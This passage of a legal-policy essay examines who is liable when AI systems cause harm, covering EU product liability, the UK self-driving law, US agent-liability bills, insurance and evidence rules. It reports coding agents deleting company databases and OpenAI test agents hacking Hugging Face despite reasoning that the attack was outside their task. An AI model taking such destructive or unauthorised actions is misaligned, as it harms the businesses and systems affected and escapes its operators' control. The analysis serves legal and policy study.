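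The ruling could be expensive. Schneier cites tests that found mistakes in about 10% of the summaries, and calculates that five trillion searches a year would produce 16,000 wrong summaries every second. That figure would be right only if every search produced a summary, so the real number must be lower, and most errors harm nobody. Later in June, Schneier wrote about what would follow "if the German ruling holds", so its effect was not yet certain. In Ontario, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over a summary that wrongly called him a sex offender. He doesn't need to have relied on the summary, because defamation law protects the person a statement is about.

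### When a software supplier acts for an employer

Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. That gives a sensible result, but the legal doctrine doesn't quite fit. A hospital is liable for its nurse's carelessness because the nurse has committed a wrong, and software cannot be careless in the legal sense. Courts can avoid this problem by treating what the software does as the deployer's own act, as the tribunal did with Air Canada. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation or blame one another.

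*Mobley v. Workday* concerns an agent in the ordinary legal sense, a company that acts on behalf of another. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers using Workday and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

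Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers. US employment discrimination laws mostly bind employers, but they define "employer" to include an employer's agents. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed the case to proceed on that basis. It reasoned that employers had allegedly handed Workday a traditional part of their job, deciding which candidates to reject and advance. A spreadsheet supplier would not qualify as an agent, because a spreadsheet only carries out the employer's own sorting.

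Mobley can try to show that the screening disproportionately affected a protected group, without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. If he does, the defendant has to justify the practice. The impact ratios in New York's hiring audits measure this kind of effect. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for a nationwide collective action over age discrimination, which other applicants aged 40 and over can join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

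If Mobley's theory succeeds, an applicant rejected by dozens of employers that use the same supplier could bring one claim against that supplier. That seems fair where the supplier designed the scoring and the employers can't inspect it, but less fair where an employer set a discriminatory criterion and the software merely applied it.

*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a simpler way to sort these cases, which three Harvard researchers modelled on medieval English law about dogs. They would classify an AI system by how dangerous it is and whether somebody can answer for it. A city's advice chatbot is like a Pomeranian, whose owner pays for the occasional bite. Software that drives a car or sorts emergency patients is like a pit bull, which needs closer regulation but still has an owner. Systems without an identifiable owner raise a separate problem.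 The comparison works less well when a system has several owners. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic developed the model, Cursor built it into a product, PocketOS used that product, and Railway built the interface through which it acted.

### Naming the responsible company in advance

After the fatal crash in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to prevent that outcome for truly self-driving cars.

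Under the Act, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The vehicle must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. This company must show that it has the money and ability to carry out that role. The regulator can fine it, order it to correct faults or suspend the authorisation. Withholding safety information from the regulator, or giving it false safety information, can be a crime.

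The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who is not guilty of an offence for how the vehicle drives itself. They must still insure the vehicle, and take over when it signals them to with enough notice. If a vehicle operates without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, an injured person claims from the car's insurer, which must pay for harm that an insured vehicle causes while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim therefore doesn't have to prove that the software was defective, which leaves the dispute over engineering to two companies that can afford it.

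The government plans to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. The Act would not have helped Benavides's family directly, because a car that needs its driver to watch the road could not get authorisation, and McGee would have remained the driver. But the Act makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. That offence addresses the complacency behind the Key Largo crash more directly than a lawsuit six years later.

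### The EU's list of defendants

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is broader. It expressly counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet, and this includes AI systems. The directive applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It excludes free and open-source software supplied non-commercially. It also does not treat information as a product, so a false sentence in a search summary would be a poor basis for a claim.

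For a defective product, an injured person can claim against:

- the manufacturer, which for an AI system includes the provider under the AI Act
- the maker of a defective component, such as a model built into another firm's device
- anyone who substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control
- the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative, if the manufacturer is outside the EU, or a firm that stores and ships the product if neither of these exists
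- a distributor that fails to identify one of the others within a month of a request
- an online marketplace, if it lets consumers believe that it is the seller or controls the seller

If the insulin accident had happened in Lyon, with a device sold after the start date, the patient could sue the device's maker and, if the model itself was defective, the model's Californian developer. Each would be liable for the full loss, and they would have to divide it between themselves afterwards. The patient would need a different kind of claim against the hospital, because using a product does not make the hospital its manufacturer.

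Under the Directive, unlike Florida's rule, a third party's carelessness does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. On the jury's figures, Tesla would have owed the full $129 million and could have sought McGee's share from him, but it would not have owed punitive damages.

The Directive also makes manufacturers responsible for defects that arise after sale from their own updates, or from a failure to supply necessary security updates. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction of data. Data used for professional purposes does not count, so PocketOS would have had no claim for its deleted database. The Directive also changes the rules of evidence in the claimant's favour.

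National laws will still differ, although the Directive is supposed to produce uniform rules. The law firm Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that only Hungary had adopted its legislation by June 2026. Governments can choose whether a manufacturer escapes liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Sweden and Germany plan to keep this defence, and Finland does not. The defence could matter a great deal for AI, since developers often don't understand why their models fail.

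### How contracts move the loss

A judgment decides who pays the victim, but the firms involved have often agreed beforehand who will ultimately bear the cost. Their agreement may include an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses from a certain kind of claim, or a liability cap, which limits what one party can recover from the other.

Suppose a court orders a clinic to pay a patient €1 million and finds that the supplier of its AI system was 70% to blame. If no contract says how they share the loss, the clinic could usually recover €700,000 from the supplier. If a contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees of €60,000, the clinic bears €940,000. If the clinic also promised to indemnify the supplier against patients' claims, it might bear the entire loss.

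Such terms do not bind the patient, who can still sue the supplier directly. Frankfurt Kurnit's analysis, summarised by PYMNTS, notes that contracts between businesses and vendors do not bind consumers or regulators, and that courts may be sceptical when the party disclaiming responsibility designed or controlled the agent. The Directive also forbids manufacturers to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person by contract. If the clinic has indemnified the supplier but goes bankrupt, the supplier still has to pay the patient and can't recover the money.

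Contracts can usefully give a risk to the party best able to control it. They can also give it to the party with the weakest bargaining position, which then pays for accidents it can't prevent. Learned Hand's formula shows why this matters for safety as well as fairness. Suppose a cloud provider has 10,000 customers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance every year that an agent will delete its data by mistake, at an average loss of $20,000. The expected loss is

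10,000 × 0.001 × $20,000 = $200,000 a year

If the provider can prevent nearly all of this harm by spending $50,000 to add a delay to all deletions, it clearly should. Each customer's expected loss is only $20 a year, which is too little to justify even an hour of checking what its tokens allow. If the contract makes customers bear the loss, the deletions will continue, because the provider will save its $50,000 and the customers will sensibly do nothing.

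The supplier is not always the party best placed to prevent harm. Railway could delay deletions for all its customers, but only PocketOS could have removed the powerful token from a file its agent could read. In Benavides, the two sides agreed that in the last five seconds before the crash, McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid it. During the three months before the crash, however, Tesla had a record of his 23 lockouts and could have kept Autopilot switched off for him.

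Courts and legislators should therefore refuse to enforce a cap or indemnity where it protects a supplier from paying for a fault that only the supplier could have found or repaired. A small firm with a standard subscription can't negotiate that exception as a large deployer can, and it will rarely have the money to compensate the people its software harms.

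## Are there harms for which nobody can be held responsible?

Tesla, Air Canada and Workday disputed their liability, but each was an identifiable company that a court could hold responsible. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would increasingly cause harms for which nobody could fairly be held responsible, a problem he called the responsibility gap. His argument concerns blame, but the law may also have a gap, where a victim has suffered a loss and has no valid claim against anyone.

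### Matthias's argument

Matthias's paper, *The Responsibility Gap*, can be set out in five steps:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee its behaviour and had enough control to change it.
2. The maker of a learning machine does not write the rules it follows. The machine acquires them from data and experience, so the maker can neither foresee nor control what it will do in a particular case.
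3. The user can't either, and usually knows even less about the machine.
4. The machine itself cannot bear responsibility.
5. Some harms therefore have nobody who is responsible for them.

The second step has held up well. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) also describes AI as producing outcomes that developers and deployers cannot fully anticipate. Matthias was thinking of machines that keep changing their own rules while in use, whereas developers usually fix a language model's parameters before release. But a fixed model can still behave unexpectedly when given a new combination of instructions, files and error messages.

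The first step is easier to dispute. People at PocketOS and Railway controlled the conditions that let one deletion command do so much damage, even though nobody at Anthropic or PocketOS could have predicted that the coding agent would send it that Friday.

### Many hands, and the nearest pair

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described a different obstacle, which she called the problem of many hands. When many people each contribute a little to a harm, it may be impossible to find one whose contribution was both serious and blameworthy. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programmers, engineers, managers and hospital staff had all played a part.

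Unlike Matthias's gap, this problem can arise even if everyone controlled their own part and could see its risks. AI agents make it worse by adding intermediate steps. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Farrar that an agent may split one task among thousands of subagents, and that no human can then easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. Good logs would make that easier, but they would not show how much blame each contributor deserves.

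In practice, people rarely leave the blame unassigned. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish observed that it tends to fall on the human operator closest to the accident, even one who had little control over the system. She named this the moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its maker instead.

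The Tempe crash fits her description, since prosecutors charged the operator and not Uber. The operator had been looking at her phone and deserved some of the blame, but she was not the one who had switched off Volvo's automatic braking or removed the second operator. The employee who approved the €120 lamp refund would be an even clearer case. A manager could blame the employee by pointing to the approval in the log, although the screen had not shown the one fact that would have revealed the mistake.

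### Choosing to use an unpredictable system

Deploying an unpredictable system is a choice, and whoever makes it can foresee the general kind of harm without foreseeing the particular event. Similarly, a person who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground is responsible if it bites a child, even though they couldn't predict which one. After an agent wiped SaaStr's database in July 2025, any firm that gave a coding agent access to live data could foresee a deletion like the one at PocketOS.

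This reply to Matthias is weaker the first time a system fails in a new way. Arguably, nobody could have expected hundreds of OpenAI's test agents to join an attack on another company. Developers who run such tests today can't make that argument. Every well-publicised incident therefore narrows the moral gap, which is another reason to publish investigations.

Compensation does not depend on blame. Under strict liability, a court can order a blameless company to pay because it ran the risk and profited from it. In a 2016 paper on what he calls the retribution gap, the philosopher John Danaher argued that people who suffer a serious injury often want to see someone condemned for it, and a payment from a company that did nothing wrong doesn't meet that wish. He is probably right, but a legislature can accept that more easily than it can accept victims being left with unpaid hospital bills.

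### Crimes that require intent

The clearest legal gap concerns hacking. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. If a human employee had written the same thing, a prosecutor would have had excellent evidence of intent. But the agents are not legal persons, and nothing in the published reports suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack. Victims can also sue under the Act, but they must show that someone violated it, so they face the same difficulty.

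Stanciuc reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, that nobody may be liable for an agent's act even if a person would have committed a crime by doing the same thing. A victim can still sue for negligence, but American courts often reject negligence claims by strangers who have lost only money, without any injury or damage to property, and the cost of cleaning up after an intrusion is mostly that kind of loss. Product liability may not help either. Ramakrishnan, who favours developing negligence law for the makers of foundation models, lists internal deployment among the activities that product liability has trouble covering, and most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal prototype.

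Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objects to treating agents as independent actors. He promised in September to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", according to Brinsa, and wants to use the powers the FTC already has. He suggested that its authority over companies that conceal data breaches could extend to AI developers.

Ferguson's approach is useful against a company that blames its software, but it does not supply the missing intent. The transcripts from the Hugging Face attack also do not fit his remark that audit trails show such systems following instructions. His view of developers' liability is fairly narrow. In 2024 he dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake reviews. He argued that the provider of a tool with lawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer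 will use it to break the law; OpenAI had no such customer.

Gervais and Nay propose a way to fill the gap without treating AI as a person. As Jones Walker, a law firm, summarises their work, a court could treat an agent's conduct as intentional for the purpose of a particular legal rule and then hold a human or company responsible for it. In their words, the AI is "the means of attribution, not its target". This seems right for compensation but is harder to defend for prison sentences, because an engineer could go to jail for an intention that no human had.

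### Is existing law enough?

The Trump administration thinks existing liability law will keep AI companies careful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, argues that existing liability laws would work better than new rules, according to *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). The president has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of control. In late September, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House that he called "morally binding", but an injured person cannot enforce them.

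Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made a respectable case for relying on existing law. He told a Senate subcommittee that the common law is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations, and that state injury law and the FTC's powers could both hold AI companies to account. But Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he also saw the need to prove intent as a limit on criminal law, and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it remains unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm.

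Courts could settle that, but slowly. Benavides's family waited six years for a verdict over a car crash, even though the driver and manufacturer were known. As recently as 2 December, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) found essential gaps in liability for agents, especially for model developers. So Bessent is right about the principle, but the law does not yet do what he wants.

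### The bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act to deal with hacking. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, it would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in three ways:

- An operator would face criminal and civil liability for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage.
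- A developer would face both if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to take reasonable precautions.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute either.

A "should have known" standard does not require proof of intent. Leading developers test their models' hacking skills before release, so they could hardly deny knowing about those skills. The parties would instead argue in court about which precautions were reasonable.

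Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, goes further with her Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which would make developers liable for harm their agents cause even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill is meant to make suing easier for third parties.

Suppose each copy of an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $2 million of damage to a stranger's systems, an expected annual loss of $2,000. A filter that costs $500 a year would halve the risk. A second filter would remove the remaining risk but would cost $3,000.

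| | First filter | Second filter |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | $500 | $3,000 |
| Expected loss it prevents | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Careless to leave it out? | Yes | No |

A sensible developer buys only the first filter under either rule, and each copy still causes an expected $1,000 of harm a year. Suppose each copy earns the developer $800 a year after the cost of the filter. If the rule is reasonable care, strangers bear the loss, so the developer will run as many copies as it can sell, although each does $200 more harm than it earns. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $200 a year on each copy, so it would have to raise its price, find a cheaper second filter or run fewer copies.

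Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. It is inadequate for agents that can damage strangers' property, and Trahan's strict liability rule is better. Strict liability would discourage some useful products, which is the usual objection to it, but mainly those whose customers won't pay enough to cover the damage.

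Neither proposal is close to becoming law. Trahan described hers as a discussion draft in a release carried by Targeted News Service. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the Hawley-Murphy bill as introduced, but in Hawley's release, also carried by Targeted News Service, the senators only "announced" it. An older and broader bill, the AI LEAD Act, went to the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2025. Individuals as well as attorneys general could sue under that bill, and deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it, according to the committee's summary. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would give developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI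 Liability* (2026).

### Harms too large for any company to pay

Even strict liability has little effect on a risk that would bankrupt the company. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is

$10 billion × 1/10,000 = $1 million

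It has no financial reason to spend more than $1 million on removing a risk that costs everyone else $99 million.

Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes punitive damages for near misses, in which a system does modest harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe. The company would pay for the risk it created as well as the harm it did. If a near miss has a 1 in 10 chance of happening first, a court would need to award $99 million ÷ 0.1 = $990 million to make up a $99 million shortfall. This would require a change in the law. Florida, for example, usually caps punitive damages at three times the compensation, so a near miss that did $5 million of damage could lead to only $15 million in punitive damages. A court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened.

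### Insurance, funds and legal personhood

Congress could instead require developers to carry liability insurance, as drivers must. The insurer would then pay victims up to the policy's limit, even if the developer went bankrupt. An insurer that can tell safe systems from dangerous ones will also charge less for the safe ones, which rewards developers for taking precautions before anyone gets hurt.

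Insurers cannot yet do this well. Douglas reports in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that the opacity of AI models makes both foreseeability and causation difficult to establish. Some insurers are excluding AI from their policies instead. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm from generative AI. W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for some of its professional and directors' policies, covering any actual or alleged use of AI. A small firm could therefore deploy an agent and learn only after an accident that its ordinary business policy doesn't cover the harm. Compulsory insurance would work only if the law also restricted such exclusions or set up a pool to share the risk.

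US law on nuclear accidents already combines insurance with an industry pool. Each large reactor's operator must carry about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared pool of roughly $16 billion. But the law limits the industry's total liability, so the public still bears part of the largest risks.

A compensation fund is most useful when nobody can find the defendant. The Harvard researchers who compared AI systems to dogs use "wolves" for dangerous systems without meaningful human oversight or an identifiable owner, such as a future network of agents that earn money and create more agents. The agents in the Hugging Face attack, which Farrar describes as one version of this, belonged to OpenAI. A closer match would be an agent that someone built from a freely available model, ran on rented computers and abandoned. In Britain,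 the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates victims of untraced and uninsured drivers, using a levy on motor insurers. A similar levy on AI developers could compensate victims of untraceable agents. Because careful and careless developers would pay the same, the levy would give them little reason to be careful, so it should supplement liability rather than replace it.

Legal personhood would make the agent the defendant. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the Commission did not take up the idea. An agent can pay damages only out of money somebody has given it. If it owned $10,000 and did $2 million of damage, the victim would lose $1.99 million, and its developer might escape liability. Companies would have good reason to give their riskiest agents as little money as possible.

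A legislature could also give AI agents legal duties without making them liable to pay. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* argues that it will become harder to judge agents by asking whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. Agents may soon copy themselves or erase their own memories, and no human can do either. That is a good reason to write rules for agents, but a developer or deployer should still pay when an agent breaks them.

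| Remedy | Who pays | Effect on incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Murphy bill | A careless developer or reckless operator; otherwise the victim | Rewards reasonable precautions against hacking, but not fewer risky agents |
| Trahan's draft | The developer, up to what it owns | Makes the developer count all the harm it can afford to pay for |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, out of premiums | Rewards safety if insurers can measure it |
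| Compensation fund | All contributing developers | Weak, unless contributions depend on risk |
| Legal personhood | The agent, up to what it owns; otherwise the victim | Rewards companies for giving agents little money |

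## How can a court decide a case when the system cannot be fully explained?

Even when the law gives a victim someone to sue, the victim usually has to prove the case with evidence that the defendant holds. Suppose a French hospital buys an insulin device, launched in 2027, that is like the one in Ohio. A patient who needs 4 units receives 40 and suffers brain damage. The nurse remembers seeing "40" on the screen. The device's maker says the screen showed "4.0" and the nurse missed the decimal point. The maker has the log of what the screen displayed, which would settle the dispute.

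The burden of proof is the duty to prove a disputed fact, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Many people who answered the EU's consultation on product liability saw this burden as an obstacle, according to the law firm CMS. Chambers' *Defective by design* says that makers typically know far more about their products than the people those products injure.

### What the EU's new rules change

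The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers software. It leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but makes it lighter. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider trade secrets and other people's interests. The court can restrict how the parties use a secret, and it can require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which helps if the evidence is several gigabytes of machine records. A defendant that shows it needs the claimant's evidence can also ask for disclosure.

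Article 10 adds rebuttable presumptions, which are facts a court takes as proved unless the other side disproves them.

| If the claimant or the court establishes that | The court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the harm | A defect |
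| The product is defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, causation or both |

The rule in the last row was written with products like AI systems in mind. To win under it, a claimant has to show that her version of events is likely, not just that a neural network is opaque.

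EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. A correction in May 2026 made the Directive cover products marketed on the day of the deadline, as well as those marketed later. If a country is late, claimants there generally cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private company. The patient would have to ask the court to read the old national law in line with the new rules as far as possible, or sue the state for the delay.

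### One overdose with three different logs

Suppose the maker discloses a complete log showing that the nurse entered the correct readings, the model returned 40 and the screen displayed 40. That is an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, so the court presumes a defect. Brain damage is a known result of a severe insulin overdose, so the court also presumes causation. Nobody has explained why the model returned 40, and the patient doesn't have to. If the log had shown "4.0" on the screen, she would probably have had to sue the hospital instead. She could still argue that the display was a defective design, since medication-safety bodies have long warned against writing a zero after the decimal point.

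Now suppose the maker has the log but refuses to disclose it. The patient shows that her claim is plausible, using the nurse's statement, the hospital chart and a blood test, and the court orders disclosure. If the maker still refuses, the court presumes a defect, and causation follows as before. The maker may try to rebut this with other evidence, such as proof that the software could not display a dose above 10 units, but a judge will want to know why it won't produce the log.

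The patient's position is much weaker if the device never recorded what it displayed. Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so the maker has nothing to withhold. If a safety law had required a log, she could argue that its absence was a breach. But the AI Act's logging duty won't apply to medical devices until August 2028, and the maker could reply that logs help people investigate overdoses, not prevent them. The nurse's testimony alone might persuade the court. If it doesn't, she has to show that proof is excessively difficult and that a defect is likely.

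An expert could run the same software version thousands of times on the readings in her chart. If it displays 40 even occasionally, the nurse's account becomes more believable. If it never does, the result would help the maker, though it could not rule out a rare fault.

The maker is therefore better off never making a log than making one and withholding it, which discourages makers from keeping logs. If a maker could cheaply have recorded a safety-critical output and chose not to, courts should presume that the missing record would have supported the claimant.

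### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

These rules do not help with the patient's claim against the hospital, which depends on proving carelessness. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for such claims in 2022. The Council of the European Union described it as common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for fault-based claims over AI. The directive would have let courts order providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, and presume carelessness if they refused. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused the system's output.

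In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Critics had argued that the product rules and the AI Act made the proposal unnecessary, but the product rules don't cover a lost job or a company's deleted database. EU equality law does shift the burden of proof to an employer once a rejected applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, but those facts are hard to get. The EU Court of Justice held in 2012, in *Meister*, that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, although a refusal to give any information could count against the employer.

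### Discovery, lost evidence and falling barrels

American claimants rely more on discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other that is relevant and proportionate to the case. Lawyers can also question employees under oath and get records from outsiders, whereas Article 9 applies only to the parties to the lawsuit. In the copyright litigation between *The New York Times* and OpenAI, a judge ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. She later ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

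A company that pleads trade secrecy usually still has to disclose the evidence, but under a protective order. The judge may restrict documents to the other side's lawyers and experts, or let an expert read source code only on a computer without an internet connection. This is a reasonable way to treat one claimant fairly, but it can keep the same evidence from the next victim, who may have to start again.

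If a company disobeys a disclosure order, a federal judge can treat disputed facts as established or, in serious cases, rule against the company outright. The rule for lost electronic records is more lenient. It applies only if the company should have kept the records because it could foresee a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, and cannot restore or replace them. The judge can then order what is needed to repair the harm the loss caused the other side, but can tell the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable to the company only after finding that it intended to deprive the other side of them. Intent also mattered in the Benavides case, where the judge declined to treat Autopilot as defective and made Tesla pay for recovering its crash data.

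| Log | EU product claim | US federal lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | The claimant can use the other presumptions | The jury weighs the log with the rest of the evidence |
| Withheld despite an order | The court presumes a defect | The judge can treat disputed facts as established |
| Deleted when a claim was foreseeable | Unclear whether this counts as a failure to disclose | The judge can repair the disadvantage; a harsher penalty needs proof of intent |
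| Never made | The gap alone creates no presumption | Usually no penalty |

A claimant who has no log may still be able to rely on the accident itself as evidence. In 1863 an English court held that a barrel of flour does not normally fall from a warehouse window unless somebody has been careless, so the injured passer-by did not have to show who had done what. American courts adopted the idea and apply a similar one to products. In 2013 a federal judge in California let a claim over an accelerating Toyota go to a jury even though the claimant's experts could not identify the precise software fault.

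This works less well for AI systems that involve several firms. An agent can delete a database even if its developer was careful, and no single company controlled everything that led to the PocketOS deletion. California's Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in a 1944 decision about a patient who woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. It let him sue the doctors and nurses who had looked after him while he was unconscious, and left them to explain what had happened. Courts have mostly confined this approach to medicine, but it would suit a customer harmed by an agent whose logs are spread across three firms.

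### The Post Office and its computers

A presumption can also favour the party that owns the computer. Britain's Post Office used Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, in its local branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. It also prosecuted many subpostmasters. Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 of them between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon, which turned out to be faulty. An Act of Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024.

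English law once required the prosecution to show that a computer was operating correctly, under a 1984 statute (Green, 2023, *Computer says guilty*). Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, and courts returned to an older presumption that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary (UK government, 2025, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*). Subpostmasters could hardly find such evidence, since they were not IT experts and lacked the forensic accounting skills to locate faults in the system (Solicitors Journal, *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*). One of them, Seema Misra, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant.

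It is less certain how much the presumption itself contributed. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports no known subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted it, although critics say it effectively reversed the burden of proof. The Post Office's failure to disclose what it knew about Horizon's faults caused much of the harm. Still, a prosecutor has little reason to look for faults if the court will assume there are none.

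The presumption also rests on poor statistical reasoning. Suppose that in any month software invents a shortfall in 1 of every 1,000 branches, while a subpostmaster steals in 1 of every 5,000. The software gives a correct account of 99.9% of branches. But among 5,000 branches it will show about five false shortfalls and one real one, so the chance that a particular shortfall is false is

5 / (5 + 1) ≈ 83%

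A court that hears only about the disputed branch needs to know how often the software reports false shortfalls compared with how often people steal. It can't work out either rate from the software's overall accuracy.

Reform has been slow. The UK government's call for evidence closed in April 2025. The government warned that making prosecutors prove that every device works correctly could delay cases, because so many prosecutions involve digital evidence. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that in February 2026 members of the House of Lords proposed a clause that would have made prosecutors show that the hardware and software were reliable. By March the peers expected the government to change the Criminal Procedure Rules instead and leave the presumption in place. One peer objected that this preserved "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be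 reliable", as Parallel Parliament records. Baroness Kidron asked how a defendant could challenge a fault without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee did not discuss the matter at its June meeting, but it agreed that its rules cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible (*Minutes*, 2026). New rules could therefore improve disclosure, but they would probably not remove the presumption. Parliament should remove it for software that calculates a disputed result, such as a shortfall or a risk score. Ordinary text messages and photographs could stay under the present rule, which would address most of the government's concern about delay.

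### Proposed Rule 707

The US has its own gap, which concerns AI conclusions offered as evidence. Expert witnesses must show that their methods, including any AI tools, are reliable, but a police officer who types a question into a chatbot is not an expert witness. In an example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), no rule squarely stops the officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

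In August 2025, a committee of judges and lawyers published proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, which would apply the standards for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence. The committee received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules agenda book* (2026). Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and some saw no problem yet that needed a rule. On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule, according to its chair's report, Furman (2026), *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. The committee redrafted the text to cover only AI and to require advance notice to the other side and, except in exceptional circumstances, an expert.

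The committee planned an October symposium on whether the rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. Officials have since been "inching toward mothballing" the wider project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Ontario has gone further and was due to produce the text of its civil rules on AI-generated evidence in November, according to Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026).

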